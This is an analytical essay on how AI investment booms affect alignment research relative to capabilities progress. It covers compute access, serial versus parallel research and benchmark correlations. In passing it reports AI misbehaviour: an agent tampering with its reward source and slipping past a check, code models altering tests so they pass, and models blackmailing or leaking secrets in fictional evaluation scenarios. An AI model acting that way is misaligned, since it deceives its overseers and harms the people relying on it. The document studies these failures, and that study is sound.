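Public supercomputers are small by industry standards. Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the H100's generation, roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Safety researchers share it with scientists from many other fields. It is large enough to study a model that someone else has trained, but too small to train one that competes with the newest commercial models.

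### Access to closed models

The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Outsiders can pay to send a closed model questions and read its answers, which is enough for many evaluations. But they can't examine its internal activity, and they can retrain it only in ways the developer permits.

Outsiders with access to a model may still lack the evidence to check a company's claims about it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examines Anthropic's argument, in a February 2026 risk report, that its models posed very little risk of automating AI research. The argument depended on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which an outside researcher could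 not have repeated even with unlimited use of the model.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the division of computing power. This should make the company easier to check, but it won't necessarily help an outside alignment program that wants to run its own experiments on Anthropic's models.

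### Open-weight models as a substitute

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and study it without the developer's permission. Researchers can record its internal activity, train flaws into it, remove its safeguards and publish everything needed for others to repeat the work. The developer can't withdraw their copy during a project, as companies sometimes do with closed models.

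Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Epoch AI compares this gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months. Public benchmarks may understate the gap, since developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. In an earlier comparison, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

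The lag matters more the later a failure first appears. If a type of deception becomes observable in closed models 18 months before transformative AI, a four-month lag leaves outside researchers 14 months to study it. If it becomes observable only six months before, they have two months, or none with the longer lag seen in cybersecurity.

The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model when Epoch AI analyzed it in May 2026, has a trillion weights. Even in a compressed format they take up 500 gigabytes, which requires the memory of at least three of Nvidia's GB200 chips just to hold them. Retraining the whole model takes far more memory than running it. A researcher with one ordinary graphics card has to wait longer for a comparable model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year.

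For some questions a small model is good enough. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Its developer, the nonprofit Ai2, publishes its training data, so researchers can look for the data behind a behavior and retrain the model without that data. Most developers of open-weight models release only the finished model.

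Open models are well suited to testing interpretability methods, finding out how easily people can remove safeguards, and measuring what criminals could do with a model that no company can switch off. Researchers can't use them to learn whether a particular closed model has a hidden goal or whether its developer's monitoring would catch it, or to study failures that only the newest systems are capable of. It is also uncertain whether results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, and this uncertainty affects capabilities researchers too.

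### When the boom makes chips scarce

A boom increases the demand for chips as well as the supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI-generated text was growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to produce it only 3.4-fold. It called the figures highly uncertain but thought a shortage was probably near. In a shortage, each chip a company gives to its safety team would cost it more in lost sales. Outside researchers would pay more for the newest models and might have to use older or smaller ones.

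OpenAI's superalignment team is the best evidence that safety research can lose out to other work when chips are allocated during a boom. Managers were refusing the team's requests while the company's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. The team was short of chips because it had low priority, and a larger supply did not fix that.

However, safety teams can gain chips even if their share shrinks. If a company's computing power quadruples, its safety teams have more than before as long as their share falls by less than 75%. The table shows the results of three rules for dividing the chips, assuming that safety staffing stays the same and that safety research responds to computing power with the elasticity of 0.45 that Tadepalli uses for capabilities.

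| Safety's allocation when total computing power quadruples | Safety's computing power | Speed of safety research | Elasticity of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 4 times | 1.9 times | 0.45 |
| Share falls by half | 2 times | 1.4 times | 0.23 |
| Fixed amount, as in OpenAI's promise | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |

The middle row is close to the elasticity of 0.2 that earlier sections assumed for alignment research, though the halving is only an example. If safety research needs less computing power than capabilities research, as Anthropic says, the true elasticities may be lower. If capabilities research keeps a constant share of the chips, it becomes 1.9 times as fast, and safety research keeps pace only in the first row.

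Customers compete with capabilities researchers for chips too. In 2024 OpenAI used more of its computing power for research than for customers, but by 2025 the split was about even. If serving customers takes the same fraction of computing power from alignment and capabilities research, it slows both. It lowers the odds that alignment research finishes first only if alignment research loses a larger fraction than capabilities research, or if its speed depends more on computing power.

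A company that wants to give safety research more chips can take them from either customers or capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives. But it also exposes the world for longer to the risks at each level of ability, and it delays the better services that finished systems would give customers. If those services are valuable enough, taking the chips from customers is the better choice. Otherwise, some chips should come from capabilities research as well.

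In Gan's main example, customers give up most of the computing power early on. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Taking chips from capabilities research as well would improve the result by no more than one percentage point. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety researchers learn. Gan also tested rules that give safety a constant share. Choosing among them before anyone knows how well safety research works makes the result only slightly worse, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

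## Direct effects that can be mistaken for common causes

The two timelines can also move together because progress in one field changes the speed of the other. Capabilities progress gives alignment researchers new models to study, and it can also affect their work by causing alarm and creating commercial demand. Techniques can spread between the fields too. A regulator or funder who wants to improve the odds, rather than just estimate them, needs to know how the correlation arises.

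Suppose a regulator halves the speed of capabilities research, so that the median time to AI rises from 8 years to 16. If common causes are the only link and the correlation is 0.5, the 12-year program's chance of finishing first rises from 31% to 64%, much as with the government-imposed delay considered earlier.

Now suppose that the correlation comes entirely from a direct effect, and that halving the speed of capabilities research slows alignment research by a factor of √2. If the spreads are equal and all the uncertainty about AI's arrival is about the speed of capabilities research, the correlation is again 0.5. The slowdown then raises the program's median to 17 years and its chance to only 47%, so it still helps, but about half as much.

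The effect of moving money between the fields depends less on this distinction. By the earlier counts, a lasting transfer of 1% of the money that AI companies raised in 2026 would multiply safety grants by 2.6. With the same elasticities, this would cut the program's median to 9.9 years and raise its chance of finishing first to 40%. Capabilities research would slow by only about 0.5%, so alignment research would lose little even if it depended heavily on capabilities progress.

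### Alarm at visible progress

Some people fund safety research because AI has improved enough to worry them. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI sooner than they used to, mainly because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of agentic coding (in which AI does programming tasks by itself), AI companies' revenue growth and their own daily use of AI.

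AI companies' revenue can affect safety funding in two ways. It gives Coefficient Giving, whose money has come mostly from Facebook stock, evidence that powerful AI may be close. It also raises the value of AI companies' shares, which makes future donors richer. The first is a direct effect of capabilities progress, and the second is part of the investment boom that drives both fields. If investors kept bidding up AI shares after the models had stopped improving, the second effect would continue without the first.

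Safety funding might also fall more slowly after a slowdown than it rose during the boom. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even on long timelines, and it has promised some groups several years of funding. But a team it launched in 2025 plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, and that work would lose much of its purpose if progress stalled.

Visible AI progress also attracts researchers to alignment. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that gradual progress would bring in many people who aren't motivated by existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), while after a sudden jump in AI's abilities, most of the available experts would be people who had worried in advance. Incidents can also draw in researchers, as when outside investigators examined the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face,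 which TNW described.

Governments also tend to act after a technology's capabilities have become clear. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing OpenAI's reasoning, argues that time is most valuable once very powerful systems exist, because officials then have a reason to regulate and safety researchers have the right systems to test. Its two writers don't fully accept the case they set out.

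In the discussion below the essay, one reader guessed that a pause might add six months at today's level of AI but remove three at a more advanced level, because chips would keep improving during the pause and AI would advance faster afterwards. In that case, a pause helps alignment research if a later month is worth less than two of today's. Another reader thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, so by that estimate the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30. Both readers' numbers are guesses. A third reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff.

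### Failures that cost companies money

Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that their customers notice. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests, or to write code that works only on them. Customers would then get software that doesn't work. They also notice when a model ignores instructions, invents facts or insults its users. As companies sell models for longer and more valuable tasks, these failures cost more, and developers can justify spending more to prevent them.

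Commercial demand for fixing failures is weaker when the failures look like success. If a model cheats in a way that neither the customer nor the developer can detect, nobody complains. A very rare failure may barely affect sales even if it would be catastrophic. Companies also have little to gain this year from solving problems that will appear only in much stronger systems. Competition may push them towards the cheapest fix that satisfies customers.

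A reader of alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave an example of a fix that might not last. Alice trains an AI agent in an environment that contains the source of its reward, and the agent learns to tamper with that source. She then penalizes the agent whenever a simple search shows that it could easily reach the source from where it is, and the tampering stops. Bob replies that a more capable agent could pick up useful knowledge through innocent-looking exploration and later combine it into a plan that the search would miss. A company might stop at Alice's fix because its product now works, but an alignment program would also have to address Bob's objection.

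### The dispute over human feedback

Alignment research can also speed up capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model trains to produce answers that score well. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI as a first step towards supervising more advanced AI. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and some safety researchers concluded that this safety research had brought dangerous AI closer.

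Christiano defended work on RLHF by arguing that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. He said that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that other training methods worked nearly as well at the time. He also argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

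One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic argued that ChatGPT's success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its convenient chat format and to progress in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed.

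The available comparisons weren't enough to determine how much RLHF had contributed. OpenAI had trained one model on the answers that human reviewers rated highest and its successor with RLHF, but the two may also have differed in other ways. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of the results of using the next best method, and called it economically unviable. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

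Another reader argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a lot even if someone else would eventually do it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

The main disagreement was smaller than it first appeared. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. If the median estimate for advanced AI is eight years away, 16 weeks is about 4% of the remaining time. The same research would then have to shorten a 12-year alignment program by 4%, or about 24 weeks, to keep the odds of finishing alignment first unchanged. If AI came only one week sooner, shortening the program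 by a week and a half would be enough.

Early work on RLHF may not have saved alignment researchers much time. Christiano had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on much smaller models. He was off by a factor of about 100 in model size, so researchers might have lost little by waiting for companies to develop RLHF themselves. He called this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact.

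### Safety scores that rise with ability

If better models are automatically safer, capabilities researchers are doing part of the alignment work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how often this seems to happen. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as math and reading, and combined the results into one capabilities score. They gave more weight to tests that separated the models well, and the score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings. A positive correlation means more capable models tend to score as safer.

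| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
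| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. That fraction depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They counted GPQA, a science exam, as one because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. The WMDP result is unsurprising, since models that know more will usually know more about weapons.

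The correlations don't show that ability makes models safer. A more knowledgeable model may answer more of TruthfulQA's questions correctly, which would be a direct effect. But newer models may have had both more safety training and more computing power, and companies with large budgets can pay for both. In the discussion of *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a co-author agreed that the correlations don't establish causation.

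Later studies of how models behave found weaker or less consistent links between safety and general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured how readily models use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of about 0.10.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and found that models that did better on knowledge tests also completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding this behavior. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, though the change could be due to chance. Small samples had misled them before, when an apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64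 in seven models, disappeared in a group of 18.

The largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), partly supports *Safetywashing*. It ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with scores on ability tests than with one another. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, did not follow this pattern. Models that did well on one of these two kinds of test tended to do badly on the other.

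Desai and colleagues also found that scoring methods can create misleading correlations. In the subset of benchmarks they examined, scores on two benchmarks tended to correlate more strongly if the benchmarks shared a scoring format than if they were meant to measure the same thing. A shared format is a common cause of the scores, and it may be unrelated to how safe the models are.

A funder could use such studies to identify problems that better models are likely to solve without a separate alignment program. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that would persist as models improve. If capabilities progress is what solves the other problems, slowing capabilities research wouldn't give researchers more time to solve them.

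### Technology coupling

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends strongly to lead to another, either because the second is needed along the way or because it is an obvious next step. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes his example, in which people trying to copy a human brain in software may learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Someone deciding whether to support brain emulation should therefore consider the effects of both technologies. Canceling an emulation project might delay neuromorphic AI, but not an unrelated kind of AI that drew on the same investment boom.

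RLHF fits the definition fairly well. A method that trains models to give answers people prefer has an obvious use in commercial chatbots, so developing it for alignment was likely to improve products. Research on detecting hidden goals is less closely tied to capabilities, because a company can sell a useful model without knowing how to inspect its goals. Such research could still help the company find out why a model fails and improve it.

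In the other direction, capable models tend to lead to commercially useful alignment work, such as training models to follow instructions. Capability is less closely linked to other safety properties. In Wang and colleagues' study, one model blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and another in 1%. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on who built them. After adjusting for those scores, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks.

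### Changing one input at a time

One way to tell a direct effect from a common cause is to imagine changing one input, while holding fixed everything else that could affect both fields, and ask what else would change.

| Imagined change | What to look for | Link it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator slows capabilities research, but budgets stay the same | Alignment research slows | A direct effect through alarm, commercial demand or new models to study |
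| Companies keep making progress but hide it from the public | Outside safety funding grows more slowly | Alarm at visible progress |
| AI share prices fall, but companies have enough cash to continue their research | Safety grants fall | Donors' wealth |
| A donor with no AI shares doubles alignment funding | Capabilities research speeds up | Alignment techniques that spread to capabilities |

Some of these changes could involve several links at once. In the last case, for example, alignment groups might also use the money to hire capabilities researchers, which would slow capabilities research and hide any benefit it got from the alignment groups' techniques. A forecaster would have to hold staffing fixed as well to see the effect of the techniques alone.

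Policies rarely change just one input. A regulator who slowed capabilities research would probably also lower AI share prices and donors' wealth. By the earlier estimate for grants, halving share prices would slow alignment research by only about 2% today. Less alarm about AI and fewer new models to study could slow it more, but nobody has measured how strongly alignment research responds to either.

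## Why a boom speeds some alignment programs and not others

The elasticity of 0.2 used so far is a rough average over alignment programs whose elasticities differ because they need very different things. A team that tests new models can use almost everything a boom provides, including staff, chips and the models themselves. A small group trying to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal may have little use for any of these, and a boom mostly leaves them less time to finish.

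### What limits four kinds of program

Evaluations and training methods are the easiest to expand. One team can test a model for deception while another tests its hacking skills, and each new employee can take on another test. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the rule of thumb that alignment work is easier to divide among many people the closer it is to observing how current systems behave.

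Interpretability is harder to classify. Researchers can apply a working method to many parts of a model at once, but they have to find one first. One of Soares's readers pointed out that this early stage may have to happen step by step. The work can also depend on having a good enough model to study. According to the reader, nobody can make sense of what small image-recognition networks learn from handwritten digits, while the features larger networks learn from photographs are mostly understandable.

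Some mathematicians look for guarantees, such as a proof that a training method will make unsafe behavior acceptably rare if the training is long enough and certain assumptions hold. Resolution, the new alignment organization funded by Coefficient Giving, pursues such guarantees and says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Once someone has stated a conjecture precisely, many people can work on it at the same time, and anyone with the right mathematical background can check a proof.

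The slowest programs try to build new foundations. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes a group of five who want a new theory for understanding minds. Their current projects deal with the nature of concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the basis of game theory. A thousand extra chips would probably do little to answer such questions, unless AI systems used the chips to do the research themselves.

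The table leaves that possibility aside. Its entries are judgments, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Program | More staff | More computing power | Newer models | What a boom can't easily supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and training methods | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect | Evidence about systems that don't exist yet |
| Interpretability | Large once a method exists | Moderate | Moderate | The method |
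| Mathematical guarantees | Moderate | Small | Small | Good definitions |
| New foundations | Small | Almost none | Almost none | Years of uninterrupted thought |

### Soares's 25-year strands

Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so adding people doesn't shorten it. Soares gives an invented example in which aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four serial strands, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

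Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the strands and 36 on the pieces. The program's speed is proportional to its staff up to 40 people, an elasticity of 1. Hiring more than 40 wouldn't shorten the work any further, so the elasticity drops to zero.

If AI is 26 years away, this program has a year to spare. A boom that brings AI two years closer makes it fail, even if the boom also pays for all 900 shareable person-years.

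Soares wrote the note to answer researchers who defend work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment more. He thinks they are usually giving up serial time, which is scarcer, to get shareable work done. He has the same objection to the hope that many talented people will join the field once dangerous AI is obviously close. The newcomers might do many person-years of work, but they would have only a few calendar years to do it.

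The argument also assumes that capabilities research has less serial work left than a serial alignment program does. If AI still required a 25-year strand of its own, a boom could not bring it much closer and so would not endanger the program. Another reader raised this issue by asking whether Soares had a similar model for building AI, and guessed that he believed capabilities research had less serial work left. Several others in the discussion thought that AI mainly needed scaling up. Capabilities research also has limits on how far work can be divided. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, these limits are tight enough that automating research and development speeds up technological growth but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

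### One boom, three outcomes

In Soares's example people can do the shareable work while others are busy with the strands. Often it has to wait. One participant in the discussion argued that once researchers have invented a framework for how to do alignment at all, an enormous number of engineers could help to implement and improve it, but that the field was still far from that stage. If the shareable work can't start until the serial work is finished, the completion time is

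$$A = S + \frac{P}{n}$$

where S is the number of serial years, P the number of shareable person-years and n the number of researchers.

Three hypothetical programs have ten researchers each, and AI is due in year 14. A boom doubles every program's staff and brings AI forward to year 10. A slump halves the staff and delays AI to year 20.

| Program | S | P | No change (10 people, AI in year 14) | Boom (20 people, AI in year 10) | Slump (5 people, AI in year 20) |
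|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shareable | 2 | 130 | 15 years, too late | 8.5 years, in time | 28 years, too late |
| Mixed | 6 | 60 | 12 years, in time | 9 years, in time | 18 years, in time |
| Mostly serial | 10 | 20 | 12 years, in time | 11 years, too late | 14 years, in time |

Before the boom, a funder who looked only at expected completion dates would see no difference between the mixed program and the mostly serial one, because both take 12 years and would finish two years before AI arrives. With the boom, the mixed program finishes a year before AI arrives and the mostly serial program a year after. More hiring can't make the mostly serial program finish in time. Even with 1,000 researchers, it would finish a week after AI arrives, whereas the mixed program needs only 16 people to finish in time.

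The boom speeds up the mostly shareable program enough for it to finish in time, when it would otherwise have been too late. If any one of these programs would be enough to make AI safe, a funder could back both the mostly shareable and the mostly serial program, and one of them would finish in time in each of the three futures. Two mostly serial programs would both finish too late in a boom.

The formula also gives each program's elasticity. For a small change in the number of researchers, the elasticity of research speed is the fraction of the program's length that shareable work takes up:

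$$\frac{P/n}{S + P/n}$$

With ten researchers, this elasticity is 0.87 for the mostly shareable program, 0.5 for the mixed one and 0.17 for the mostly serial one. It falls as a program grows, because adding researchers shortens the shareable part but not the serial part. After the boom doubles the mixed program's staff, its elasticity is 0.33, which is why its margin over AI narrows even though it started with about the same elasticity as capabilities research in this example.

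If a 12-year program's elasticity with respect to staff is 0.2, the program consists of 9.6 years of serial work and 2.4 years of work that can be shared among staff. Quadrupling the staff would cut it to 10.2 years, compared with about nine years if the elasticity stayed constant at 0.2.

If a program hardly responds to a boom, its completion date also hardly changes with the date AI arrives. By the limit derived earlier, if the program's elasticity is 0.17 and that of capabilities is 0.5, shared drivers can produce a correlation of at most about 0.3. The common shortcut of assuming that a program takes a fixed amount of time is therefore less misleading for foundational work than for evaluations.

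### Is theory really serial?

Soares's main evidence comes from the history of science. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without withdrawing for years to rethink the basic concepts. He also believes that fields often start from subtly wrong ideas, which only a new generation of researchers can see past. If alignment needs three such generations, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

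These famous cases were chosen because they were slow and depended on one person, so they can't show how often theory works this way. Even general relativity fits imperfectly, since Albert Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915 but made much of his progress after 1912, when his friend the mathematician Marcel Grossmann showed him the geometry he needed. The right colleague can shorten a chain of reasoning even if a hundred others couldn't. In the example above, the mostly serial program would be ready in time for AI's arrival in year 10 if better people cut its serial work from ten years to a little under nine.

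Some of Soares's readers doubted that alignment needs so much theory. One noted that his examples all came from mathematics and theoretical work, whereas engineering can go much faster when enough people join in, as it has in wartime. Another found the argument persuasive only if success means a comprehensive theory of alignment. A practical craft without rigorous foundations might be good enough for AI up to roughly human ability. If so, S could be quite short, at least for the first systems that matter.

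More people can also try rival approaches at once. This doesn't shorten any one approach, but it raises the odds that one of them is fast. If AI arrives in exactly eight years, the earlier model gives a single 12-year program a 31% chance of finishing before it. With five equally promising approaches, the chance that at least one finishes in time is 84%, provided that their successes are independent. If a boom brings AI forward to four years, a single approach has only an 8% chance, and a funder has to pay for about four of them to get the odds back to 30%.

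The calculation optimistically assumes that approaches are independent, when those that share a mistaken idea will fail together. It also allows for a lucky approach to finish very quickly. Soares has described a bleaker possibility in which every leading researcher's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years. Adding researchers would then save no time. He has observed that talented newcomers to alignment tend to pursue their own directions and rarely speed up existing researchers. He had also tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success.

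Resolution is betting that these problems are partly organizational. It doesn't know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so it is running several together, each with its own research director. It expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. Separate organizations that exchange ideas every six months can do so only six times in three years. People who work in the same building can do so six times in a week. Some of what looks like serial time may be time spent waiting for these exchanges, and money can reduce that wait.

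Faster exchanges help until researchers meet a problem nobody knows how to think about. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, told 80,000 Hours about experiments that METR's Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Barnes was studying debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. People stood in for the AI systems and argued about physics problems whose answers the judge didn't know. Barnes found ways for a dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to prevent them, and quickly ran the debates again. Then the dishonest side started winning with long, complicated arguments that contained an error neither debater could locate. The quick fixes stopped there, and Irving says the field still has no good solution.

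Even if Soares is right that serial work is the bottleneck, funders may not be able to tell which work is serial. One reader argued that prioritizing serial work assumes somebody can allocate researchers well, and that the knowledge this requires may come from shareable research. Barnes's team couldn't have known about the hidden-error problem before running the debates.

### What theorists say they lack

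Irving's main constraint is time. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within two to three years, and says he would be more hopeful about alignment if AI progress weren't accelerating. But he doesn't think theory is inherently slow. Alignment is at most 25 years old, and for most of that time few people worked on it and they explored only a couple of approaches. Good definitions might still be fairly easy to find because so few people have looked. He says AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of success with experiments have taught them to rely on those instead.

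Theorists disagree about whether newcomers could help. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 online post, describes how AI's success at proving theorems has left many mathematicians wondering what to do next. In the discussion of the post, a theorist who had left alignment research a couple of years earlier doubted that anyone could direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. They thought that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would still not come close to a solution.

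Another participant complained that many of the open problems are intractable or badly defined. For example, some theories of rational choice need an account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists, so someone has to work out philosophically what the account should look like before mathematicians can start. Others replied that Resolution and the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, could use mathematicians now.

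Few people have the right mixture of skills for the least defined problems. MATS describes applicants' suitability for one theory project as roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. Work on well-defined problems is easier to divide up. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government program, is building tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work. But verification only establishes that a system meets its specification, and for advanced AI the specification is often what's missing.

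### What money for theory can buy

Theorists now benefit from the boom too. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

Hiring will take longer. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch in mid-2026. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research nonprofit, so it has so far mostly moved existing theorists rather than added new ones. Resolution admits it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new groups. It doesn't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring, though Gillen's team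 hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later.

The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute is meant to enlarge the supply. Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in July 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. The institute is also organizing a winter school with the Alignment Research Center on using the internal workings of neural networks to estimate what they will do. The school will be held at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley.

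There seem to be enough willing mathematicians. *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's page for a six-week program in late 2025, says that many want to contribute but lack a clear way in. A semester gives them one and suits problems that others have already defined. Thirty people working for half a year do 15 person-years of research, but none has more than six months in a row. For serial work, the institute's value will depend on how many visitors keep working on the subject afterwards.

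Tsimerman's description of the problem sounds more like Soares's strands than Soares's shareable pieces. "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," Tsimerman says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He thinks mathematicians are well suited to such problems because they are used to building things before they know the answers. He is also trying to remove delays unrelated to thinking, so the institute will skip peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes or blog posts instead.

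AI companies have also put some money into outside theory work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that Resolution's founders from the AI Security Institute used to run. OpenAI says it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

This money may do more than a low elasticity implies. Elasticities describe the effect of expanding an existing program, but a program with no researchers never finishes, whatever its mix of serial and shareable work. Participants in the discussion about mathematicians recalled that MIRI had mostly given up on completing its technical agenda in time. Gillen's team is continuing that line of research at Resolution, with several people who worked on it before. A funder can gain more by keeping five such people at work than by adding 50 to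 a large evaluation team, provided AI progress leaves them enough years.

A boom may not help foundational programs. Longer timelines would give them more time and more help from outside. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that if general AI came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, there would be another 8 to 18 years of progress in subjects such as mathematics and philosophy. Gillen expects his team's work, like most AI safety work, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed the work up, and isn't sure how much it will. He thinks efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence are generally more important than technical safety research.

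## Whether alignment is hard in the worlds where AI is hard

The shared-difficulty thesis is that alignment needs more research in the possible futures where building AI needs more, which would make the covariance of $\ln D_A$ and $\ln D_T$ positive. For example, AI might be late because nobody understands how minds work, and the same ignorance could hold up a theory of how to align them. Ten more years before transformative AI would help Gillen's team only if whatever delayed AI didn't also make the team's problem harder.

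### What "hard" means

Calling a goal hard can mean that it needs a lot of research, that extra effort brings less and less progress, or that people will reach it late, and a goal can be hard in one of these senses without being hard in the others. Nate Soares of MIRI is a well-known pessimist about alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he attributes this in large part to almost nobody working on the obstacles he considers central, such as how to aim an AI at any goal at all, and denies that it is because he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He therefore expects a large A partly because $S_A$ is low on the work that matters, and a late date with that cause is no evidence that alignment tends to be hard in the worlds where AI is hard.

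Other researchers express alignment's difficulty as a ratio, such as an aligned AI taking 1.5 times as long to build as an AI whose developers ignore safety. At that ratio, an aligned AI takes 12 years if AI takes eight, and 24 if AI takes 16. Suppose the ratio is uncertain but unrelated to how long AI takes, and that the logarithms of both have a standard deviation of 0.8. The correlation between A and T is then about 0.7. Anyone who defines difficulty this way has therefore assumed a strong link before looking at any evidence.

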